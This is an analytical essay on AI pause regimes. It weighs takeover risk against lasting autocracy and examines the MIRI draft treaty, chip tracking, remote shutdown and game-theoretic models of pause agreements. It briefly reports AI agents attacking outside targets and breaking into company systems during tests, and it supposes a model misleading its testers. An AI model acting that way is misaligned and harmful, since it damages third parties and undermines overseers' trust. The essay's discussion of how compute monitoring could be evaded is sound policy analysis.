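# Government Control of AI Algorithms and Compute: The Risk of Concentrated Power Weighed Against Misalignment

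## The pause and the two dangers being compared

A pause on artificial intelligence (AI) is a legal limit on how powerful an AI system anyone may build, together with the agencies and agreements that enforce it. Its supporters fear that companies will soon build systems that nobody can control. To enforce the limit, a government has to know who owns large numbers of AI chips and be able to stop the owners from using them. In stricter versions, the government also polices research. Some people who take the danger from AI seriously think this government power would be the greater danger.

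Suppose a country sets up a licensing office. Nobody may train an AI system above a certain size without its permission, its inspectors work in the data centres, and the president appoints its director. In the first year, the office refuses a licence to a company whose last system misled its testers. In the fifth year, under a new president who wants to stay beyond his term, it refuses a licence to a company whose owner backs the opposition and approves a larger system for the interior ministry. A judge or voter would have a hard time telling the two refusals apart, because both cite the same statute and rest on technical evidence that the office keeps secret, for reasons that may be good.

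### Compute, algorithms and training

The systems in question are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers through training rather than by hand. They start from random values, give the network some text or a task, measure how far its output falls short, and shift each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. They repeat this an enormous number of times. The first long round, called pretraining, uses general data, costs the most, and gives the system most of its abilities. Later rounds shape how it behaves.

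Building and running AI systems both take compute, the processing power that engineers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or count in specialised chips. So a government that controls the large data centres controls who can build a powerful AI and, to a fair extent, who can run one on a large scale.

The other ingredient is the algorithm, which includes how the network is laid out, how training adjusts it, and what data it is trained on and in what order. Algorithmic progress means that researchers keep finding methods that reach the same performance with less compute. If lawmakers set a fixed limit on compute, developers can therefore build stronger systems within it every year, unless the government keeps lowering the limit or restricts the research itself.

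### Losing control to AI, and losing it to a ruler

Training rewards outputs that score well, but this doesn't guarantee that the system has learned the goal its developers intended. A system that pursues some other goal is misaligned. AI systems have already done damage on a small scale that nobody asked for. Anderson Morris recounts in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* that agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked outside targets in July 2026, and that models from its rival Anthropic broke into three companies' systems during security tests. These incidents are far less severe than the outcome that worries pause advocates most, AI takeover, in which misaligned systems permanently disempower or kill humanity. Most takeover scenarios involve superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms the best humans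 at nearly all intellectual work.

The likelihood of a takeover depends heavily on two unknowns. The first is alignment difficulty, or how much time and research it would take to make very capable systems reliably do what their developers intend. The second is timelines, or how soon systems capable of takeover, or of replacing human workers and soldiers, could arrive. A pause gives more time for alignment research, which helps most if alignment is hard but solvable and the dangerous systems are close.

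The second danger is a concentration of power, in which control over decisions that affect everyone shifts to one person or a small group, with few effective checks. This has happened often in history, but it usually ends, because rulers die, lose wars or elections, or find that the army will not follow orders. Lasting autocracy is autocracy that none of these events can end. AI makes it a more serious prospect than it used to be, because a ruler whose soldiers and officials are machines depends less on people who might refuse to obey.

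### Forms of restraint

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, uses "capability restraint" to mean any steering or slowing of AI development for safety. His essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* first divides capability restraint by who has to act.

A single company can restrain itself without a regulator in two ways. If it is ahead of its rivals, it can use its lead to do safety work without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead. It can also drop out of the race, slowing down even though others will overtake it, perhaps because it refuses to be the company that destroys humanity, whatever others do. Dropping out raises hardly any concern about concentrated power, though racing to gain a lead in the first place may raise more. Burning a lead provides extra time only until rivals catch up,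 and dropping out does not remove the danger from the companies that keep racing.

Restraint by many companies at once usually needs an enforcer, and within one country the obvious one is the state. Carlsmith describes a familiar arrangement in which a company, before taking a potentially dangerous step, submits a safety case, a documented argument that the step is safe, to a regulator that develops no AI of its own. The regulator then forbids the step ("red-lighting") or approves it ("green-lighting"). The companies still compete and keep their secrets from one another. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft in roughly this way without building any or limiting the market to one manufacturer. Carlsmith is fairly relaxed about this form of control, partly because governments already have the power to block or approve new technologies.

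That comfort depends on a regulator that the head of government cannot control. The aviation comparison is weakest here, because a president who controlled aircraft certification could ruin an airline, but one who controlled AI licensing could decide which organisation gets the country's most capable AI workers and, eventually, its most capable AI soldiers.

Coordination is harder between countries. People usually describe an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks this may be too pessimistic. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if your rival does. If you are sure your rival will rush, you have a reason to rush too. But if the eventual risk falls to 10% when neither side rushes, then rushing while your rival holds back adds 40 percentage points of extinction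 risk, and winning may well not be worth that to you. Each country would then hold back as long as it expected the other to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and an agreement is easier to keep in this situation than in a prisoner's dilemma. However, Carlsmith also points out that a leader who does not believe in the risk will rush anyway.

Even two willing governments would need to protect their secrets from each other. A convincing safety case for a frontier system contains the methods a rival would most like to steal, and an international inspectorate would employ the rival's citizens. No neutral body exists that both sides would trust with this material. Everyone could share everything, but that would come close to merging the world's AI development into a single project. Alternatively, one country or bloc could grow strong enough to impose limits on the rest. These two forms of restraint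 trouble Carlsmith most. He worries above all about one country or coalition enforcing restraint through AI-powered military dominance, even if democracies are the ones doing it.

Green-lighting has a lot to do with this. A flat ban needs a way to find violators, which can be intrusive, but it treats everybody alike. An authority that approves next steps also chooses who takes them first. Some advocates would drop green-lighting and forbid everything. Carlsmith argues against relying on a total ban because he doubts it would last for decades, and because the time is supposed to go into alignment research, much of which needs real and fairly advanced systems. His recommendation looks more like a permanent structure, with new conditions at each level of capability, than a single pause with an end date. His reasons are good as far as safety goes, but such a structure would also give each successive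 leader the power to halt or approve development.

"Pause regime" therefore covers any set of laws, agencies and agreements that stops or slows AI development beyond some level and enforces that limit, even if its designers would never call it a pause.

### From the 2023 debate to Carlsmith

The modern argument began in 2023 with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asking AI companies to stop training their largest systems for six months. Later that year, an organiser at the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on the idea among people who mostly agreed that AI could be catastrophic. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that nobody in the debate defended the six-month pause itself. Some participants wanted to pause just before dangerous systems arrive, for about as long as the lead over less careful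 rivals. Others wanted to halt until a regulator was in place, to stop altogether, or not to pause at all.

Nora Belrose, in the last group, argued that a pause would cut alignment researchers off from the systems they need to study and drive development underground or abroad. She also argued that a treaty strict enough to succeed would involve some degree of global tyranny. Matthew Barnett worried that a temporary halt could become indefinite, and would then either collapse suddenly or need ever harsher international pressure to maintain. David Manheim, who favoured a regulator, replied to Belrose that arms treaties tend to do some good even when they fall short, and that none had yet produced a global tyranny. Alexander called the worry about world dictatorship "silly", arguing that when global treaties go wrong, they go unsigned or don't work.

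Alexander's point partly answers the fear of a world government. It is a much weaker answer to the fear of a national one, since a leader can misuse controls inside his own borders even if the treaty that justified them has no effect. Astral Codex Ten also quotes Manheim's conclusion that most of the disagreement in the exchange came from different predictions and little from different values. People who were optimistic about alignment opposed a pause, and he thought most of the pessimists were open to evidence that particular systems were safe.

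In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, David Schneider-Joseph, writing as thedavidsj, argued that whoever strictly controlled the world's compute could use that control to create a permanent authoritarian society, and that a period of democratic backsliding is an especially bad time to establish such control. He had advised the US government on chip export controls and accepts some of them, but objects to the most severe controls.

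Carlsmith's essay of 19 March 2026 is the most careful recent case for restraint, and it leaves the comparison between the two dangers open. He supports serious effort towards restraint and names the concentration of power as his most salient worry about it, but says that working out restraint's net effect on that risk is beyond the essay's scope.

### Pause politics in late 2026

For most of this history, outsiders were the ones demanding that AI companies pause, but in 2026 people inside the companies began asking for a slowdown. Thousands of AI company employees signed a letter asking Washington to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies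 must slow the rate at which they improve their models. According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), his two main reasons were that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI and that OpenAI's agents had carried out the July attacks. He thought an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both said they agreed.

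Amodei said in September that he was not asking for a pause in training. In his 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable", chiefly because he believes authoritarian states must not get there first. Yet the same essay sets out principles for federal law that include mandatory testing and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, says he wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Someone would have to decide when a model had reached a threshold and whether the safety gains were good enough, so such a law, like a pause, raises the question of who should have the power to block or approve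 AI development.

Anthropic also announced a small pause. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work had not gone well enough by then. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. In the classification above, this is burning a lead. WPXI reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. No company can get his extra year or two from so short a lead, and by his figures the United States as a whole could barely get one year without China's cooperation.

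Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders have only Anthropic's documents as evidence for both the original date and the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. The newsletter grants that the delay was probably real, since the company had already disclosed one in a share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, makes a more basic complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself. OpenAI responded on the same day as Amodei's second essay with a statement by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the statement proposes flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass humans.

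President Trump opposes a slowdown. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported in September that he treats AI as a contest with China that the United States wins by regulating little, and that his allies dismissed the companies' warnings as overblown or self-serving. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, summed up his stance as "all gas, no brakes" and thought federal agreement on regulation almost unimaginable that year. Still, his administration had moved that summer to limit the release of some powerful models.

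At the other end of the range, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have a bill that would ban building more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports. Sanders has separately demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause development, and threatened action in the Senate if they do not. Free Beacon, which opposes both the bill and an AI treaty, argues that the bill would let other countries overtake American companies. The bill's one advantage for limiting concentrated power is that a flat ban on building gives officials fewer favours to hand out than licensing does. It would also leave all existing data centres with their current owners.

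The November elections changed the odds of some law passing, though probably not of that one. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report new Democratic majorities of at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Voters approved more than 40 state and local measures to restrict data centres, and in one exit poll 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The firm sees interest in both parties in ideas ranging from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence, and notes that incoming member William Lawrence of Michigan campaigned for a pause on AI development. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

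But overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a statute needs either Trump's signature or the votes of many Republicans. If one passes, the executive branch will run it, so any power lawmakers write into it will go first to a president who did not want it and then to successors nobody can name today.

### The question

Whether "a pause" is safer than "no pause" has no general answer, because the proposals differ so much in what they forbid and in who does the forbidding. A more useful question is under what conditions a given pause regime removes more risk than it adds. Let T be the probability of AI takeover and A the probability of lasting autocracy. Counting only these two dangers, a regime that lowers the first and raises the second is worth having when

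(badness of takeover) × (T without the regime − T with it) > (badness of autocracy) × (A with the regime − A without it).

As an invented example, suppose a regime cuts the chance of takeover from 20% to 12% and raises the chance of lasting autocracy from 5% to 10%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the regime helps, because it removes 8 points of risk and adds 5. It does harm if lasting autocracy is twice as bad as takeover, because the added 5 points then count as 10. Schneider-Joseph thinks a permanent tyranny could plausibly be worse than no future at all.

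People tend to forget the last term, the chance of lasting autocracy without the regime. If unrestrained AI development has a 9% chance of giving some company or government unchecked power, the regime in the example adds only 1 percentage point to that risk and is still the better choice for someone who gives autocracy double weight. The regime can also lower the risk of autocracy, if slower progress gives courts and legislatures time to adapt. Delay also does harm, for example by postponing medical benefits, and that harm belongs on the right-hand side too.

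Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and people's estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. The regime's design is easier to examine, starting with what its inspectors may look at and whose machines they may switch off.

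## What control over compute requires

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to superintelligence, have drafted a treaty that covers both points in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary. No government has adopted any of the articles, and the researchers call their numbers best guesses. The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which would oversee a technical body. Every member country would need its own laws and officials to apply the rules at home. A few months earlier, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) had proposed a "Compute Pause Button" with much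 the same aim, which would rely more on the chips themselves for enforcement.

### Permission to train

The MIRI draft sorts training runs by how much compute they use. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires advance permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs face no international oversight. The draft also forbids using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Governments cannot recall the many existing models that are already public, but they can try to stop people from making them much stronger.

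Companies were already exceeding these limits when the draft appeared. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the threshold for the proposed ban. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can reliably tell before training what a new model will be able to do, and because better algorithms will get more out of a run of the same size. Al Ramiah and colleagues also treat compute as an indirect measure of danger, and mention 10²⁵ FLOP as the kind of starting ceiling regulators discuss, ten times MIRI's.

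Getting permission for a training run would be intrusive. The developer would have to submit all of its training code and give officials supervised access to all of its training data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors could refuse. The run could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order the developer to stop if it saw worrying behaviour. It could also exempt work such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety testing, even for runs large enough to be banned.

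This step gives regulators the power to license, with a good deal of discretion both above and below the compute threshold. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could also change the thresholds immediately, though the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want regulators to be able to act quickly, and cite the European Union, where the Commission can update compute thresholds without a full vote of Parliament. Algorithmic progress is a good reason for this. But legislators may vote for a limit that affects five companies, and an official may later lower it so that it affects five hundred.

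### Finding the chips and moving them

The draft would require anyone whose AI chips have more combined computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to keep them in a declared facility. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would find all such clusters, register the location, type and number of the chips (with serial numbers where it could get them), and move the smaller clusters into larger sites. Owners would still own their chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. But they would need the technical body's approval to transfer chips, and supervision to scrap broken ones.

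Scher and colleagues stopped at 16 because, by their estimates, a cluster that small would need two years to reach the banned level, and smaller ones are very hard to find.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy |
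| 1,000 | about 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Hard, and harder below this |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Hard |

Data centres with 10,000 or more of these chips have their own substations and give off heat that satellites can detect, and intelligence agencies probably know where most of them are. To find the small clusters, the police would have to go through sales records, question technicians, pose as buyers and watch the black market. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A staged timetable in their appendix leaves the 16-chip clusters until the second year, well after the 120 days that the treaty text allows.

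A government enforcing the treaty would know where nearly all the country's serious computing power is, and would have the authority to search for the rest and to order small owners to move their machines into buildings it watches. In the United States, it might use eminent domain, the power to take private property for public purposes in return for compensation. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also collect information about people, by having cloud companies check who their large customers are, what they intend to do and how they use the compute. Records of customers' intentions are more dangerous to an opposition party or a newspaper than a list of hardware serial numbers.

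Governments would also monitor the chip factories. This is one of the easier parts of the plan, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them, and two or three firms dominate the supply of specialized memory. Under the draft, a factory would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors could not track its output. Member governments would normally refuse exports to countries outside the treaty, and the Executive Council could cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year. These measures would give the coalition power over how much compute exists and which countries may have it.

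### Watching them run, and switching them off

Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is computing. Inspectors would therefore stay at the declared sites permanently, film the halls, and measure electricity use and network traffic. Operators would declare the computing jobs they run, and the technical body could rerun some of them to check that the declarations were accurate. The chips would stay off if the body could not be sure of this.

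Government inspectors already work inside some private businesses in this way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without a government inspector present. But neither agency can shut down a plant remotely. The MIRI draft permits chips with a remote deactivation feature, which would let the Executive Council disable them if it could not verify compliance. Because the Council acts only by consensus, the United States and China would both have to agree. A national law could permit the same feature without that safeguard.

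Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a subtler version called offline licensing. Each licence allows a chip a set number of operations, which the chip counts as it runs. When it reaches the limit, it slows down or stops until the owner obtains a new licence, which can arrive on a physical device if the chip has no internet connection. Renewal could normally be automatic, but the authority could refuse it if someone had moved the chip to a forbidden country, or if the chip "is linked to a disallowed actor".

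I think expiring licences matter more for the risk of abuse than any of the FLOP limits, because an official can shut down a disfavoured company just by not processing its renewal application. Using a kill switch requires an order, which leaves a record and which a court can suspend.

The draft also anticipates that foreign inspectors might do lighter physical checks at military and intelligence data centres, with more of the checking done automatically. Scher and colleagues included this to make the treaty acceptable to governments, and they would still want proof that such sites do no forbidden training. But outsiders would have the least view of the computers a leader would most need to entrench himself.

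### Inspections and force

If a country suspected a hidden project, it could request a challenge inspection. Once the Council approved, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. Members would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. The technical body would share everything it learned with the United States and China, and each would also use its intelligence agencies to run its own verification.

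Under the consensus rule, either of the Council's two members could veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on spies, satellites and whistleblowers to make up for this, and there may be no better arrangement between two superpowers. But the fastest and most intrusive inspections would fall on every country except the two most able to build a superintelligence.

A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres. These could also target countries that never signed. The draft forbids using them as a pretext for regime change or taking territory,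 and requires a public statement of their purpose and a Council review after each action. The consensus rule would presumably apply to that review too, in which case the United States or China could block a finding against itself. A country wanting to leave would have to give a year's notice and then remove or disable its large clusters.

These provisions all guard against someone using more compute than the limit allows. The draft does not protect a company that a government refuses for political reasons. A president could approve a ministry's training run at 10²³ FLOP and reject a critic's without breaking any article, and the foreign inspectors in the data centre would have nothing to report. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that autocrats could misuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. They suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and multilateral control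 as safeguards, and argue that racing would concentrate power more. But they give the domestic safeguards only one sentence, although their articles specify the response to a hidden data centre down to the hour.

### Are chips like uranium?

People who are less alarmed by this tend to cite nuclear controls. Governments have tracked uranium for decades and international inspectors have monitored reactors, and the countries that allowed this did not become dictatorships as a result. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared facilities with about 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals, and most people never notice the monitoring. David Manheim made a similar point in the 2023 debate.

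Schneider-Joseph thinks the comparison fails because uranium has few uses and AI chips have many. In large quantities, uranium (other than the depleted kind) is good for very little besides making bombs and electricity. Electricity has countless uses, but an inspector who wants to prevent bombs can check the uranium and ignore what people do with the power. With AI chips, an inspector can't separate dangerous computations from harmless ones without looking at the computations, and therefore at what users are doing.

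Defenders can reply that the dangerous machines are few and very visible. This is a good answer to the problem of finding them, because sites with 10,000 or more chips are few enough for an agency to visit them all, and their owners are mostly large companies that can hire lawyers. It doesn't yet answer Schneider-Joseph, because one big data centre can have millions of users. An IAEA inspector learns most of what he needs by weighing the fuel, but an inspector who has counted the chips still has to find out what those users are doing with them.

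However, inspectors under the MIRI draft mainly need to tell large training runs from inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests, rather than sort good uses from bad ones in general. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. An inspector could therefore insist on slow cables, which would leave the chips able to serve existing models but unable to train big new ones, without reading any users' questions. Schneider-Joseph's argument therefore shows less about a ban on large training runs than he wants it to.

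This escape may not last. Al Ramiah and colleagues conclude that limits on connections will probably lose their value, citing 2025 work from Google DeepMind in which researchers trained models across scattered machines with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously required, at similar performance. The draft also lets officials examine all the code and data of permitted runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves those runs no privacy from the authorities.

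The nuclear record is also weaker evidence about the risk of tyranny. It shows that intrusive inspection can stay within its bounds for a long time, but inspectors of AI chips could control something a ruler badly wants for himself. Control over uranium gives a government a bomb and some say over electricity prices, neither of which helps much in running a ministry or watching a city. If AI comes to do the work of officials and soldiers, control over AI chips will help with those tasks.

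### Proving what a chip did without revealing it

Schneider-Joseph says no known method can pick out only the excessively risky uses of AI chips while preserving privacy and freedom for nearly everyone else. He spent months looking for one and decided that it probably doesn't exist.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, proposes a system for inspecting large AI training runs (Chinchilla was a language model). Each AI chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the neural network in its memory, and the chip's owner would keep records of every large training run. Inspectors would later read the fingerprints from a sample of chips, ask the owner to show which run had produced them, and check the records by repeating small parts of the training. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up an uninspected stock. Shavit meant the system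 to leave consumer devices alone and keep models and data confidential. But inspectors would need a way to prove that the training described in a record had produced a given network, even if the owner tried to fool them, and Shavit presented this as a problem for further research.

The more ambitious recent proposals build monitoring into the chip's casing. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs, in which a tamper-proof box holds the AI chip and a small supervising processor that monitors every instruction. If a thousand such chips train a model together, each chip's supervisor attaches a record of the computation behind every intermediate result the chip passes to another. An auditor could trace these records back to the random numbers that training began with and add up the FLOP used to produce the finished model. In principle, the auditor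 would learn the total and nothing about the data.

Nobody has such a device ready to deploy. Al Ramiah and colleagues say flexHEGs need several years of research. They think offline licensing through firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip, could be ready within a year. Intel's scheme for activating features on processors it has already sold is a precedent. But firmware resists tampering poorly, and a state or a rich company could probably get around it. Even with a perfect counter on every chip, a developer could evade the cap by splitting one big run into many small ones that each stay under it.

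Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that on-chip monitoring good enough to stop capable governments from cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop. In late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since then, so they kept the full range. Until the devices exist, they see destroying the chips as the only feasible alternative to gathering them under physical guard. In November 2026, Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* still left the technical effectiveness of audits and training records as an open question for whoever implements a treaty.

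Engineers have shown that they can count chips, seal rooms, measure power draw and unlock processor features remotely. A chip that can prove to a hostile government what it computed, without revealing anything else, exists only as a proposal. Schneider-Joseph is right for now, but whether he remains right depends on what the law requires the chip to prove. Such a proof could establish a quantity, such as total FLOP, and perhaps a few properties that engineers can define in advance. "Excessively risky" is a judgement about what someone does with a system, and I don't see how a supervising processor could make that judgement without understanding the use.

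Secure supervising chips would reduce the need for officials to read anyone's data, which would make a pause regime much less like a surveillance state. But they would also let one office cap, license or disable every large cluster in the country. The privacy debate tends to hide this tension. Keeping a company's data private would not stop the government from turning off its machines.

### Why the controls would tend to widen

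Algorithmic progress could force the controls to widen quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, the minimum size of cluster that inspectors monitor would have to shrink by the same factor. A threshold of 16 H100s would fall to a single chip in about two and a half years. A single breakthrough can speed this up without warning. The same research group estimates that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

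If this continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them all, and consider it morally undesirable to try. They would instead restrict research into better algorithms. They would also ban the design of more efficient AI chips, because these would let a hidden data centre do the same work with less electricity.

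Controls could also extend from training models to using them. The draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not clearly seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. If a government adopted the limits after developers had built a model that could do AI research, it would also have to stop people from using the model for that purpose. Inspectors would then need to know what users were asking the model to do, and slow cables would not help. Scher and colleagues warn that checking how people use models could become much more expensive, or even impossible.

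If Amodei was right in September 2026 that AI had begun to help build its successors, light-touch compute control was already becoming less adequate within a year of MIRI's draft. That would give people who worry about surveillance an awkward reason to prefer an early pause, since each year of delay would make the eventual regime more intrusive. This reason applies only to people who expect a pause eventually, because someone who thinks the danger is small can reject both light-touch and intrusive controls.

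### The clock on an agreement

Even if algorithms stopped improving, a pause would get harder to enforce as the world's stock of chips grew. The economist Gan worked out how this might affect an agreement between two rival countries.

One country leads, and the other is six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader:

follower's speed = own research + 10.6% of the remaining gap per month.

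At the start, the second term supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower's progress slows as there is less left to copy, and it needs 12 months to close a six-month lead.

If both countries agree to stop, the gap in ability stays the same, but both go on installing chips. In Gan's scenario their compute doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later has more compute to work with. If the follower begins to cheat on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, but less than six months if it waits two years. The leader has the same amount of time to notice and restart its own programme.

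Gan then asks how much monitoring it would take to make cheating unattractive. Each country gets 2.5 points if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it. If monitoring produces m discoveries per month on average and the other side has w months to respond, the chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating stops paying once

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ w, or about 0.383 ÷ w.

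Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 points per unit of m. Since keeping the agreement is worth only 1.5 points more than racing, neither country will accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 discoveries per month. The two conditions can both hold only if the response window is at least 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Discoveries per month needed | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs (racing = 1.0) |
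|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring that would keep the other from cheating, even though neither has cheated and the visible gap between them has not changed. A five-year pause, like the one the AI Futures Project has proposed, would last far beyond that point.

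The date itself deserves little weight, because Gan chose the points and the monitoring cost as illustrations and says that no evidence guides some of them. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds through month 31.8, close to the end of the example's three-year pause. If it costs twice as much, neither country would sign. Either a two-month delay in restarting or compute that doubles every three months brings the limit forward to month 10.9. At the baseline monitoring cost, no agreement would be stable with a follower that had as much compute as the leader, even if the follower were still six months behind. Gan also assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is a decisive win in itself, but in the same scenario, a leader that waited out the full three years would be overtaken and still reach the final milestone first after restarting.

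Monitoring just strict enough to deter cheating would catch a cheat in time in only 32% of cases. That is enough to deter a government that weighs the risks correctly, because it would lose so much if the agreement ended. It is poor protection against a leader who miscalculates or doesn't believe in the danger. By Gan's formula, cutting a secret project's chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take a discovery rate of about 0.19 per month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

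The threat to restart can also fail. Gan replaces the mild risks in the example with the much higher ones in the underlying scenario, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. With those risks, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than join a race. The agreement then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race safe enough for the threat to be believable.

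The direction of Gan's main result is more robust than its date, because it depends only on a growing stock of chips and a fixed benefit from cooperating. That makes the cap on chip production in MIRI's draft more important than it looks. Gan takes the growth of compute as given. If governments stopped that growth, the catch-up time would stop falling, and the agreement would stop getting harder to sustain. They would then have to decide how many chips the world may have for as long as the pause lasted. Without a cap, they would need more and more monitoring to sustain the same agreement.

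Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources. As Gan notes, it omits the harm that transparency can do to a country's security. It also omits the risk that a government uses the monitoring against its own opponents. A country that included this second risk in the cost would accept less monitoring, and its agreements would end sooner. A ruler who wanted the extra surveillance would count it as a benefit and accept more of it. On this model, two such rulers could sustain a pause for longer than two governments that worried about abusing the monitoring.

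## What control over algorithms and research requires

The case for restricting research as well as chips depends on how fast algorithms improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. This is the source of the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues assumed in the MIRI draft. A project that keeps improving its algorithms during a pause can therefore make up for missing chips over time.

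### The catch-up arithmetic

Suppose the leading companies stop at some level and a hidden project carries on with a fraction of their compute. If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of r each year, the project draws level after

years to catch up = ln(1 ÷ its share of the leaders' compute) ÷ ln(r).

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a project with 10% of that compute must wait ln(10) ÷ ln(3), or about 2.1 years, and one with 1% must wait 4.2 years. More recently, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated the yearly fall at about sixfold, which shortens the waits to 1.3 and 2.6 years.

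| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait with 10% of the compute | Wait with 1% of the compute | Basis for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 years | 7.8 years | Slow end of the 2012–2023 estimate |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | Middle of the 2012–2023 estimate, rounded |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | Middle of the newer estimate |
| 50-fold | 0.6 years | 1.2 years | Fast end of the newer estimate |

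The 1% column matters most for a secret project. Peter Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. (He helped write the MIRI draft, and is not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 debate.) One percent of the larger number is 1,000 chips, and it is unclear whether inspectors could find a cluster that small.

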